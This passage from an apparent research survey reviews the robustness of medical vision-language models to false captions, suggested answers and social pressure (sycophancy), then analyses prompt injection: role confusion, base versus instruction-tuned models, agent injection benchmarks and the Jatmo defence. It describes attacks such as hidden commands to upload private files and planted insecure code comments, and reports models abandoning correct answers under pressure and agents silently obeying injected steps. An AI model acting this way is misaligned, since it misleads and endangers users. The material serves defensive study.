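Medical training did help against suggested answers, raising accuracy from 10.1% to 41.6% in the smaller pair and from 35.6% to 75.0% in the larger. Aloe-Vision-72B did better with a wrong suggestion than with none, probably because it tends to reject whatever the prompt suggests, which removes one wrong option from a short list. An attacker could exploit this by suggesting the correct answer so that the model picks a wrong one.

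Guasch-Martí and colleagues then trained the Aloe-Vision models on 17,200 attacked examples, all from one collection of bone X-rays. On other kinds of images, the smaller model's accuracy rose to 43.8% with false captions in the prompt and 50.2% with suggested answers, and its accuracy without attacks did not fall. It reached only 13.7% when the false captions were inside the image.

In a second task, the models had to choose the box that marks the right region. Even before the extra training, false captions in the image lowered Aloe-Vision-7B's score only from 69.1% to 66.4%, while the 72B version's score fell from 72.5% to 4.0%. Guasch-Martí and colleagues had tried to remove images with the answer written on them from the training data, but both models trained on the same data, so that filtering can't explain the difference.

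### Pressure from the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give up a correct answer in order to agree with the user. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, asked 16 models multiple-choice questions about medical images. When a model answered correctly, they asked again with one of seven kinds of pressure, such as an expert's rebuke, a supposed consensus among colleagues, or a family's distress. Their measure is

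$$\text{sycophancy rate}=\frac{\text{correct answers changed under pressure}}{\text{correct answers before pressure}}$$

On average, four medical specialist models changed 70.5% of their correct answers, open general models 53.3% and three commercial models 43.6%. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical fine-tuning makes sycophancy worse, but two pairs of related models differ in opposite directions. MedGemma-4B changed 67.8% of its correct answers and the general Gemma3-4B 63.0%. LLaVA-Med changed 64.4% and the general LLaVA-7B 67.6%. The open general models ranged from 38.2% to 69.6%, so a model's family seems to matter more than its medical training.

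Lucky guesses also inflate the rate. A model that guesses correctly and then guesses again will change its answer three times out of four on a four-option question, without any wish to please. Suppose a model knows some answers, guesses the rest, and has accuracy $a$ before any pressure. If it keeps the answers it knows and guesses the others again, its sycophancy rate is

$$\frac{1-a}{4a}$$

or about 11% for a model with 70% accuracy and 38% for one with 40%. The medical models in this test had low accuracy before any pressure, so this effect should raise their rates the most.

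One medical model, MedDR, performed almost exactly as if it were purely guessing. Its rate was between 74.3% and 76.1% under all seven kinds of pressure, and guessing again would give 75%. When Xu and colleagues added a defence that tells the model to summarise the visual evidence first, MedDR kept the right answer about 25% of the time in the detailed results, which also matches guessing. Without MedDR, the medical average falls only to 69.0%, but the other three medical models may also have been guessing on some questions.

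Xu and colleagues selected questions on which some models had already changed a correct answer, so the rates overstate how often pressure works in general. The selection could also make particular models look better or worse, depending on which models' answers were used to choose the questions.

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Med-R²*, found that neither medical nor general models were consistently better at resisting misleading hints in questions about CT and MRI scans. They tested seven models of each type. With the hints present, the medical models averaged 36% at detecting abnormalities and the general ones 29%, but at recognising lesions the medical models averaged 34% and the general ones 44%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, was at the low end on detection, with 16%, and at the high end on recognition, with 71%. Ma and colleagues conclude that neither size nor medical specialisation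 alone accounts for the failures.

### Text-only clinical models

Text-only tests remove the image encoder as a source of error. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They put pressure on the model either in the first message or in a follow-up after it had answered. The figures below are percent accuracy, averaged over several versions of each kind of pressure.

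| Model | No pressure | Wrong suggestion, first message | Wrong suggestion, follow-up | Misleading background, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, general | 92.5 | 92.1 | 89.5 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, general | 90.5 | 89.6 | 87.0 | 50.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, general | 91.2 | 89.3 | 48.6 | 45.6 |
| MedGemma 27B, medical | 84.7 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 56.9 |
| MedGemma 4B, medical | 64.2 | 53.1 | 54.2 | 40.0 |

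Wrong suggestions in the first message hardly affected the general models but clearly hurt the medical ones. Size could explain some of this, since MedGemma 4B lost nearly twice as many points as MedGemma 27B. When the wrong suggestions came in a follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4 lost almost half its accuracy and fell below both medical models, while the two GPT models lost only about three points. The medical models would therefore look more robust than general ones if compared only with Claude, but less robust if compared only with GPT-4.1.

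Manczak and colleagues also sent follow-ups that only asked the model to think again, a control that Xu and colleagues' test lacks. These follow-ups barely changed the MedGemma models' accuracy, so at least in text, MedGemma doesn't guess again whenever someone questions it. Claude's accuracy fell to 69.6% when the follow-up asked it to look for unsupported assumptions, even though the message didn't suggest a wrong answer.

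Misleading background passages lowered accuracy the most. GPT-4.1 wrote four versions of them, two of which were meant to be medically accurate while favouring the second most likely answer. When the message presented such a passage as a result from a medical knowledge base, accuracy fell to 47.8% for GPT-4.1, 27.6% for MedGemma 27B and 13.5% for Claude. An attacker who can add a document to a clinical system that looks up documents can use the same method. Passages about unusual cases and exceptions lowered MedGemma 27B's accuracy by about one point, compared with 20 points for GPT-4.1.

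Older models show similar problems without social pressure. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) reworded medical exam questions without changing their meaning and gave them to general models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and clinical ones, including BioLlama3 and ClinicalBERT. Both kinds were more robust to synonyms than to changes in sentence structure. In one example, restructuring the question changed the diagnosis from chronic lung disease to fluid in the lungs.

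### Why the tests disagree

Most of these tests compare unrelated models and attribute the difference to medical training. In tests that compared a general model with its own medical version, the effect depended on the type of pressure. Sycophancy changed by a few points in either direction, while Aloe-Vision was much better than its general counterpart at resisting suggested answers. Fine-tuning a model for one exact task, as opposed to medicine in general, made it far more fragile in Pramana and colleagues' test unless the training included attacks. The commercial models here have newer successors, so their individual scores will become outdated sooner than the confounders in this table.

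| Pressure | Kind that did better | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|
| White-box pixel attack | Adversarially trained specialist, then general and broadly medical models, then ordinary task fine-tuning | Test attack of unstated strength, probably weak |
| Transferred pixel attack | Reasoning models of both kinds | Distance from the CLIP models used to build the attack |
| Image corruption, not optimised | Medical models, mainly because of one poor general model | Only two general models |
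| False caption inside the image | Neither | Nearly every model scored far below guessing |
| Social pressure about an image | Commercial general models | Low initial accuracy and lucky guesses |
| Wrong answer suggested with an image | Medical versions of Qwen2-VL | A possible habit of rejecting any suggestion |
| Misleading hints about a scan | Depends on the task | Unrelated models of very different sizes |
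| Wrong suggestion in text, first message | General models | Model size |
| Wrong suggestion in text, follow-up | GPT-4.1, then MedGemma 27B, then Claude Sonnet 4 | Choice of general model |
| Misleading background in text, follow-up | GPT-4.1, narrowly ahead of MedGemma 27B | GPT-4.1 wrote the misleading text |

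## Is the ability to follow instructions itself the weakness?

The false captions and wrong suggestions that misled medical models changed their answers but not their task. Prompt injection can change the task, but only if the model treats part of the data as instructions, so instruction tuning is an obvious possible cause of this vulnerability.

People who blame instruction-following for prompt injection may mean that the attack works only on instruction-tuned models, that models which follow instructions better are easier to inject, or that models can't reliably identify who wrote an instruction. One of these claims can be true while the others are false.

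### One channel for commands and data

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. An application that sends a general model the developer's instruction $P$ and the data $D$ simply joins the two into one string. In the simplest attack that Liu and colleagues describe, the attacker adds an instruction $P'$ and some data $D'$ of their own, and the model receives

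$$P + D + P' + D'.$$

Both instructions are ordinary text in the same string, and nothing in the string shows that the developer wrote $P$ and a stranger wrote $P'$. Instruction tuning rewards the model for doing what a request asks. If nearly all the requests in that training are legitimate, a model can score well without learning to check where a request came from.

Software developers have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language many websites use to query their databases. If a shop builds a database command by pasting in a customer's search term, a customer can type a term that ends the intended command early and adds another, and the database runs both. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the shop sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the search term separately. The database parses the command before filling in the term, so it treats the term as a value to look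 up, whatever the term contains.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models can't have an equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. A parameterised query enforces the difference between how a database handles commands and how it handles data, whereas a language model uses every token in the same way, to predict the next one. Developers can train a model to favour some text over other text, but that preference is learned, and the model still has no built-in separation between commands and data. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted program that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority.

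Strict separation would also interfere with legitimate work. A database doesn't need to interpret a search term, but a model has to interpret a review to summarise it, including any sentences phrased as commands. Users sometimes want the model to follow instructions in the data, for example when they ask a coding assistant to install a program using the steps in its manual.

### Why labels don't settle who is speaking

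With current chat models, the application puts special markers around each part of the input to show whether it is the developer's instruction, the user's message or a tool's output, such as a web page. The model should act on the user's message and treat the web page only as information.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these markers affect a model's internal activations. They put the same passages of ordinary web text inside each kind of marker and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then marked real user messages as tool output. Across four open models, the classifier still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

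This confusion also predicted successful attacks. Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a private file in web pages that an assistant had to summarise. They introduced the same command in 212 ways, some of which claimed that it came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model's activations for the command looked least like those for user text, and 70% of the time when they looked most like them. The introductions might have affected compliance in other ways, but the relationship also held among those that claimed the command came from the user.

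Other work finds signs of an attack in a model's activations. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service models whose users told them to abandon their role. From the first layer onwards, a classifier could tell these messages from harmless ones with at least 80% accuracy, but altering the early layers barely affected what the models did. Replacing the activations at one late layer with the average from runs in which the model had resisted stopped 77% to 92% of the attacks that had previously succeeded, depending on the model.

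The two results are compatible because a model can refuse a familiar attack by recognising suspicious wording, without tracking the source of the text, and then fail on an unfamiliar one. This could explain why, as Ye and colleagues note, human testers often reach success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect scores on standard tests.

### Does greater skill make injection easier?

*Silent Egress* (2026) makes the strongest form of the case against instruction-following, which is that a model that followed instructions perfectly would carry out injected ones exactly as written. This is an extreme case, and the paper's experiments used one model with seven billion parameters. The argument also assumes that perfect obedience means obeying everyone, but a model that perfectly followed a developer's instruction to ignore commands in the data would not carry out the injected ones.

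The clearest evidence that skill increases risk comes from *Self-Study Reconsidered* by Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026). They studied a way of making training data in which a model writes requests about a document and then answers them. They inserted a rule in the middle of each passage and measured how often the answer followed the rule instead of the request. The middle column below shows the results when the request was for a summary and the rule forbade summarising. The last column averages over all 17 rules and all request types.

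| Model | Rule forbids the requested summary | Average over 17 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 94.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 92.4% |

Alimaskina and colleagues say that the smallest model stuck to the requested task mainly because it couldn't carry out the competing instruction. On their account, it was no better at judging which instruction to trust. GPT-3.5 Turbo similarly resisted Base64 attacks because it couldn't read them.

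That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The small model was able to abandon a task, since it complied almost every time the rule told it to give a fixed refusal, as did the five other models in the study. It also complied 96.5% of the time when the rule was to begin its answer with a set phrase, compared with 62% when the rule was to reply with the phrase and nothing else. Limited ability seems to have protected it only against the more demanding rules.

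The average over all the rules rises steeply from the smallest model to the middle one and then falls slightly. Two larger models from Google's Gemma family show the same levelling off, with 93.8% at 12 billion parameters and 92.1% at 27 billion. Qwen3-32B, one of the models under test, judged every answer, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Other studies also found mixed results. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that sort search results by relevance and found that larger models were usually easier to inject. The trend was fairly steady for Gemma 3 but irregular for Qwen3, where attacks on the smallest version (0.6 billion parameters) succeeded 99.9% of the time in one setting. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) re-tested single-task models and found that those that did their task better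 were also easier to inject.

*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) compared models that did the ordinary task about equally well. Attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 42.5% against a compressed Qwen2.5 with 14 billion, and 27.1% against Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The difference between the two families was much larger than the difference between the two Qwen sizes, which suggests that training or the way each model formats its input was responsible.

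### Base models comply too

If instruction tuning created the weakness, a base model should be much less vulnerable to prompt injection than the same model after tuning. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) compared four base models and six instruction-tuned ones, all with 3 to 13 billion parameters, by having each complete 700 small web programs. A comment in each program described an insecure way to write the missing part. An attacker could plant such a comment in code that developers copy from a forum or a shared project.

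With planted comments, the base models produced vulnerable code 86.5% of the time on average and the instruction-tuned models 84.5%. On 700 ordinary coding tasks without planted comments, each model produced vulnerable code between 1.7% and 5.1% of the time. Three of the base models had an instruction-tuned counterpart in the study.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
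| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | 87.7% | 85.0% | 2.7 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 88.4% | 84.7% | 3.7 points |
| Granite 4.0, 3 billion | 92.3% | 84.1% | 8.1 points |

A study of only ten models could easily miss a real difference, so Munir and colleagues also ran an equivalence test. They decided in advance to treat a gap of less than ten points as no practical difference, then checked whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap fell entirely within that margin. The gap was 2.0 points, with an interval from −5.5 to +9.5, so the two groups passed. They would have failed with a margin of five points. The Granite pair failed with the ten-point margin because its interval ran from 5.3 to 11.0.

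The comparison also couldn't show much harm from instruction tuning, because nearly all the base models' outputs were already vulnerable. The Granite pair looks different when measured by safe outputs, because tuning roughly doubled their share, from 7.7% to 15.9%.

A more serious limit is that the prompt told the model to complete the parts of the program marked by comments, so even a model that obeyed only the developer would have had a reason to follow the planted comment. A base model could also write the insecure code without following an instruction in any strong sense. Programmers usually write a comment just above the code it describes, so the most likely continuation is code that matches the comment. The results show that text from a stranger can steer a base model, but not that such text can make the model drop one task for another.

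Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary tasks were a poor control, because most offered little opportunity to write a vulnerability. The difference between 86.5% and a few per cent therefore reflects the kind of program as well as the planted comment. This doesn't bias the comparison between base and tuned models, which all received the same programs. But some programs may already have contained insecure code that the automatic detectors would flag whatever the model added, which would make all the models look more alike.

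Wen and colleagues tested an attack that conflicted with the assigned task. Using identical prompts, they told a base model and its instruction-tuned version to act as a company's customer-service agent, then had the user tell each to do something else. Qwen3-4B followed the user's instruction 65% of the time before instruction tuning and 28% after, perhaps because tuning also taught the model to stick to an assigned role.

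These attacks came from the user, and the result may not carry over to instructions hidden in data. When Wen and colleagues placed the attacker's text inside retrieved documents, the tuned model complied on 25% of 600 prompts. In a smaller set that presented the text as a support ticket, it complied on 73%. The framing made at least as much difference as instruction tuning had.

### Similar ability, different exposure

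The models in these comparisons are small, and most only had to return text. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents, which carry out a job over many steps by typing commands into a computer. The 40 jobs included fixing bugs, organising files and setting up servers. Attackers' instructions appeared in material the agent might read during the job, such as file names, configuration files and the output of other programs. The aims of the 56 attacks included stealing passwords and creating administrator accounts.

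The table shows nine of the 19 models. A language model read the record of each run and judged whether the attack had influenced the agent's actions, and automatic checks looked for concrete traces such as a stolen file. The last column gives the share of jobs the agent completed when not under attack.

| Model | Attack success, judge | Attack success, automatic checks | Jobs completed, no attack |
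|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 18.4% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.8% | 9.8% | 72.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% |

The last three models completed the same share of jobs, but the attacks succeeded more than three times as often against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as against GPT-5.4. Llama 3.2 3B could do few of the jobs, yet 29.9% of the attacks against it succeeded. Evidently, being less capable doesn't protect an agent when the attacker's request is easier than the user's.

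GPT-5 fits the idea that a diligent model is easier to exploit. It often treated injected instructions as required steps and carried them out alongside the real work, completing the user's job in 94.3% of attacked runs. A user who looked only at the finished job would usually see nothing wrong. In runs without an attack, GPT-5.4 completed the same share of jobs as GPT-5, but it fell for fewer injections, so a diligent model doesn't have to be as vulnerable as GPT-5. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the judge counted 12.6% of attacks on GPT-5.4 as successful, while the automatic checks counted 19.6%. In a comparison with human reviewers, the judge tended to miss successful attacks.

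Across 16 models, attack success had a correlation of −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Higher-scoring models were slightly less exposed, but exam scores account for only about 8% of the variation in attack success (the correlation squared). A correlation this weak among 16 models could easily be chance. The calculation also leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the two models that best illustrate the question.

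The number of steps an agent took was a better predictor. Attacks succeeded more often against models that needed more steps to do the jobs without an attack, with a correlation of about 0.50. Within each model, the correlation was about zero, so the difference probably isn't due to longer runs giving the agent more chances to meet the attacker's text. Models that take many steps probably differ in some other way that matters, such as how readily they pursue side tasks.

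The software around the model also affects whether an attack works. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model, job and attack the same. Only 22.4% worked again. Part of that drop is to be expected, since they repeated only successful attacks and some of those may have succeeded by chance.

The ability to follow instructions can even help with defence, because some defences work by instructing the model. On a set of especially vulnerable jobs, Nguyen and colleagues put the user's request in brackets, told five models to obey only the bracketed text, and repeated the reminder after every step. Average attack success fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The attacks were the same ones that had worked without the defence, so an attacker who knew about the brackets might do better.

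A capable general model can also have low exposure without any added defence. According to *RAISED* (2026), attacks on Qwen3.8-27B rarely succeed on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two standard tests for agents, although neither result shows how the model would fare against a persistent human attacker.

### Which version of the claim survives

Injection also works on base models, which have had no instruction tuning. They complied in both comparisons, and tuning lowered the injection success rate in all four matched pairs. Base models probably comply because pretraining text contains many requests followed by responses, so a model that only predicts text learns to produce the response. A developer therefore can't make a general model safe from injection just by choosing the base version.

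The claim about skill is true in a limited form. An attack succeeds only if the model can do what the attacker asks and also acts on the request. If $c$ is the chance that it can and $a$ the chance that it acts on a request it is able to carry out, then

$$\text{attack success rate}=c\times a.$$

With invented numbers, an attack succeeds 27% of the time against a weak model with $c=0.3$ and $a=0.9$, and about 86% of the time against a stronger one with $c=0.95$ and the same $a$. This increase resembles the one among the Qwen3 models when producing a summary conflicted with a rule against it. If better training lowers the stronger model's $a$ to 0.2, the success rate falls to 19%, below the weak model's. Greater skill raises $c$ until the model can do nearly everything the attacker wants, and after that only $a$ can make much difference. For an easy request, even a small model has a $c$ near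 1.

Of the three possible root causes, missing provenance (the lack of a reliable record of who wrote what) has the best support. It explains why base and tuned models are both vulnerable, and why text that sounds like a user can gain a user's authority. But it can't explain why, by the judge's count, attacks succeeded twice as often against GPT-5 as against GPT-5.4, since both models receive instructions and data through one channel. Training a model to separate instructions from data can lower $a$, but doesn't guarantee that it reaches zero.

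Missing provenance is also harmless in a model that can do only one task. A summariser trained from scratch on reviews can't tell who wrote a command in a review, but it has no other task to switch to. Piet and colleagues try to get the same protection by fine-tuning a base model for a single task, to bring $c$ close to zero for every other task. The base models' high compliance makes it uncertain how completely this can work, because fine-tuning has to suppress abilities the models already have from pretraining.

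## Does training a base model for one task stop prompt injection?

Jatmo, a single-task method from Piet and colleagues, stopped almost every injection in their own tests. In a 2025 retest, injections got past every single-task model tested, although far less often than they got past a chat model given the same task training.

### How Jatmo builds a model

Suppose the shop wants a model that can only summarise reviews. The developer first collects a few hundred sets of reviews, $D_1, D_2$ and so on. An ordinary instruction-tuned model $M$, called the teacher, then summarises each set by following the developer's instruction $P$:

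$$R_i = M(P + D_i)$$

Next, the developer fine-tunes a base model on the pairs $(D_i, R_i)$. These pairs leave out $P$, so the base model learns to produce a summary whenever it receives reviews. In the finished application, the fine-tuned model $F$ receives only the reviews, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing the developer's instruction.

The teacher is itself easy to inject. Piet and colleagues consider this safe because the teacher processes only harmless inputs, but the developer has to make sure they are harmless. If a real review in the training set contained an injection, the teacher might obey it, and $F$ would then learn from that response.

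A developer with no data can have GPT-4 write some. GPT-4 produces ten sample inputs, imitates them to produce hundreds more, and puts them all in the same format. Models trained on 800 of these synthetic inputs and one real example reached 96% of the teacher model's quality. Without the real example, the news summariser did worse, because the invented articles didn't look enough like real ones.

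### The original tests

Piet and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the teacher and fine-tuned davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, on 400 examples for each of seven tasks. Some tasks needed far fewer examples, and the review summariser worked well after ten.

They attacked each model with 13 injections, ten from a public prompt-hacking competition and three they wrote for the task. They tried each injection at the start, middle and end of the test inputs. The table shows how often the best injection worked at each position.

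| Task | Quality compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo: start, middle, end | Jatmo: start, middle, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing code | 2% lower | 98%, 12%, 96% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Labelling film reviews | 2% lower | 100%, 89%, 99% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Summarising product reviews | same | 98%, 93%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Translating English to French | 1% lower | 100%, 52%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
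| Summarising news | same | 99%, 71%, 100% | 1%, 0%, 0% |
| Detecting toxic comments | same | 89%, 84%, 85% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 1% lower | 99%, not tested, 100% | 0%, not tested, 0% |

On average, the best attacks succeeded 87% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against Jatmo. GPT-3.5 Turbo also graded the quality of the summaries, translations and code descriptions, so it was comparing other models' outputs with its own.

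An attack counted as successful only if the model printed "HACKED" and nothing else. This rule could miss partial successes, so Piet and colleagues read the news summariser's output for all 3,900 attacked inputs. They found only four, two with "HACKED" in front of an ordinary summary and two that were nonsense containing the word.

The choice of attacks is a bigger problem. The ten competition injections were the ones that had worked best against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Piet and colleagues don't describe adapting any of the 13 attacks to the Jatmo models. The results therefore compare a chat model facing attacks chosen to beat it with single-task models facing mostly the same attacks.

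The zero success rates are also less certain than they look. Each injection was tried on about 100 test inputs at each position. If an attack really worked 3% of the time, 100 independent attempts would all fail with probability $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%.

### The 2025 retest

Omar Farooq Khan Suri and John McCrae retested the method in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*. They trained three base models to summarise beauty-product reviews three at a time, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. GPT-3.5 generated the 1,500 training summaries. As a baseline, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same summaries.

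Their attacks came from a modified version of HouYi, a program that generates injections automatically. *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023) introduced HouYi, whose central idea comes from SQL injection. Each attack includes a separator, which cuts off the attacker's command from the text before it so that the model treats the command as a new request.

The original program used OpenAI's models to score and rewrite its attacks. Suri and McCrae found this costly and often inaccurate, so they prepared rewordings in advance with ChatGPT and combined them with different separators. This was a broader test than 13 fixed injections, but probably a weaker one than a search that adjusts its attacks based on each model's replies.

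Each model received 72 attacks with an instruction to add the word "pwned" to the end of its output and 72 with a request for the current date. The second column shows ROUGE-L, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Overlap with reference | Added "pwned" | Gave the date | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, single-task | 0.29 | 13.8% | 5.6% | 9.7% |
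| Qwen1.5 4B, single-task | 0.43 | 26.4% | 23.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, single-task | 0.33 | 16.7% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on the same task | 0.88 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These rates are much higher than Jatmo's original ones, and the two papers' headline figures understate the gap. Piet and colleagues' 0.5% describes the best attack, while the retest averages over all its attacks. By their own count, only two of 23,400 attacked inputs got through in the original tests, or about 0.01%. (Their results table implies a third success, which hardly changes the figure.)

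Part of the gap comes from the looser definition of success. A normal summary with "pwned" at the end counts as a successful attack in the retest but wouldn't have in the "HACKED" test. For the date attacks, Suri and McCrae looked for anything resembling a date or for keywords such as "current date", so a summary that only repeated the attacker's words could have counted too. The base models and the training method also differed, and without further tests we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

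About 14 of the 144 attacks worked on the smallest model. An attacker who discovers one of those 14 can use it again, so the 10% average isn't the attacker's chance of success.

### Starting from a chat model

All 144 attacks worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though it was fine-tuned on the same summaries as the other models. Task fine-tuning alone evidently didn't protect it. Piet and colleagues had predicted that this would be true of instruction-tuned models but hadn't tested it.

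The task training data contained no injections for either kind of model, so training did not penalise following them. Any protection must come from the base model being less likely to follow injected instructions to begin with, or from task training replacing what little tendency it had to do so.

The comparison doesn't cleanly test that explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo also differs from the other three models in size, developer and pretraining. A better experiment would give the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B identical task training and then attack both.

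Results from machine translation suggest that task training can give some protection, though less than Jatmo's first results indicated. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, gave translation systems questions to translate, with an added instruction to answer them instead. General language models, given four worked examples in the prompt, answered 46% of the time. Language models fine-tuned for translation answered 26% of the time, and commercial online translators 14%.

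The fine-tuned models' advantage shrank when the attack put an imitation of a finished translation before the question. General models answered the question in 39% of these attacks, and fine-tuned models in 31%. Miceli-Barone and Sun don't separate the translation models that started as base models from those that started as chat models, so we can't tell from their results which starting point is safer.

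The success rates may be too high. GPT-4o mini classified each output as an answer or a translation, and it labelled 6% as answers even when there was no attack. Under the simpler attack, it labelled 22% of outputs as answers in a group that included many purpose-built translation networks. Such networks shouldn't be able to answer questions, so some of these labels are probably mistakes.

### Do better summarisers make easier targets?

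Across the four models Suri and McCrae tested, the better a model's summaries were, the easier it was to hijack. They conclude that quality and safety trade off, but four models would fall in this order one time in 24 even if quality and vulnerability were unrelated.

The quality measure also favours GPT-3.5 Turbo, because GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries and a high score partly reflects similarity to its writing. Excluding GPT-3.5 Turbo leaves three models, and the number of successful attacks on two of them differed by only two out of 144. The evidence for the supposed trade-off then comes almost entirely from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen.

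Other results suggest that a model can perform its task well and still resist attack. Piet and colleagues' review summariser matched its teacher's quality, yet the best attack worked on it only 2% of the time. Miceli-Barone and Sun found that systems with better translations were slightly harder to attack, although translation quality explained only about 14% of the variation. A developer therefore has little reason to choose a worse summariser in the hope that it will be safer.

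### Instruction-following that nobody trained

Base models often complied with attackers' text in tests by Munir and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues. Jatmo's premise that a base model can't understand instructions is therefore too strong. Jatmo uses that premise to argue that a version fine-tuned for one task won't understand instructions either.

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that supports Jatmo's approach. Injections written as text succeeded 66.6 percentage points more often against the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B than against the base version. For InternVL3.5-1B, the difference was 76.2 points. The paper describes the link between instruction tuning and injection success as correlational, since the two versions of a model can differ in other ways.

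These results can all be true if a base model follows an instruction mainly when that is a likely way to continue the text. Insecure code is a likely continuation of a planted comment, but a sudden change of task partway through a document is often less natural.

Jatmo, though, depends on how a base model behaves after task training. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two base models on single tasks and then gave them unrelated requests. A language model compared each answer with one from an instruction-tuned version of the same base model. The table shows how often the single-task model won, where 50% would mean equal quality.

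| Fine-tuned only on | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Narrow training made the models better at following instructions in general, except when the task was chess. A model trained only on poems would write a recipe when asked for one.

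Hewitt and colleagues think that base models can already match responses to instructions, but rarely produce the matching responses because other continuations are more likely. When they gave the base Llama an instruction and two good responses, one of which belonged to a different instruction, it assigned the higher probability to the right one 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the instruction-tuned version. Three handwritten rules were enough to raise the base Llama's win rate to 24.4% without any training. The rules favoured shorter answers, discouraged repetition and adjusted the likelihood of 15 words.

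Jatmo's near-zero attack rates came from a different kind of input, so they don't necessarily contradict this result. Jatmo's summariser received a set of reviews with an injection somewhere inside, so most of the input was familiar, whereas Hewitt and colleagues' models received whole requests that looked nothing like their training data. Their model trained on maths problems kept to its trained style when a request closely resembled those problems, and otherwise answered more like a general assistant.

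If the same is true of Jatmo models, an attack should work better when it makes the input look less like the training data. The few known successes fit that prediction, though nobody has tested it directly. The injection that worked on Piet and colleagues' review summariser was much longer than the reviews around it. In the retest, Suri and McCrae noticed that some attacks succeeded by mixing languages, and others used programming terms that made the model write code instead of a summary.

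The chess result suggests that tasks with a narrow range of outputs might be safest. The chess models replied to almost everything with a chess game, which Hewitt and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of ways a game can begin. A classifier has even fewer possible outputs, and none of the injections worked on Jatmo's three classification and scoring models. Even so, Hewitt and colleagues advise developers to test a single-task model as thoroughly as a general chatbot before releasing it.

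Base models may also have become better at following instructions since davinci-002. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that more and more mainstream models are trained on instruction data before the usual instruction-tuning stage, and *OctoThinker* (2025) also calls the practice increasingly common. In *UltraBERT* (2026), the model followed some instructions without any further tuning, even though instruction data made up only 2.5% of the pretraining mixture.

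Removing instruction data from pretraining wouldn't solve the problem completely. OLMo's developers didn't deliberately include any, and training the model on a single task still made it follow instructions. Suri and McCrae suggest that models also learn to do this from ordinary web pages, such as tutorials and programming forums.

### What the method leaves exposed

Jatmo needs a separate model for every instruction an application uses, and a developer who changes an instruction has to train again. This is manageable for a shop that repeatedly summarises reviews, and may even cost less, since a small model can do the job. It is impractical for a chat assistant, whose users make a new request every time.

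The method also doesn't stop evasion attacks. In the toxicity test, the attacker tried to make the model print "HACKED", but a real attacker would more likely want the model to label an abusive comment as harmless.

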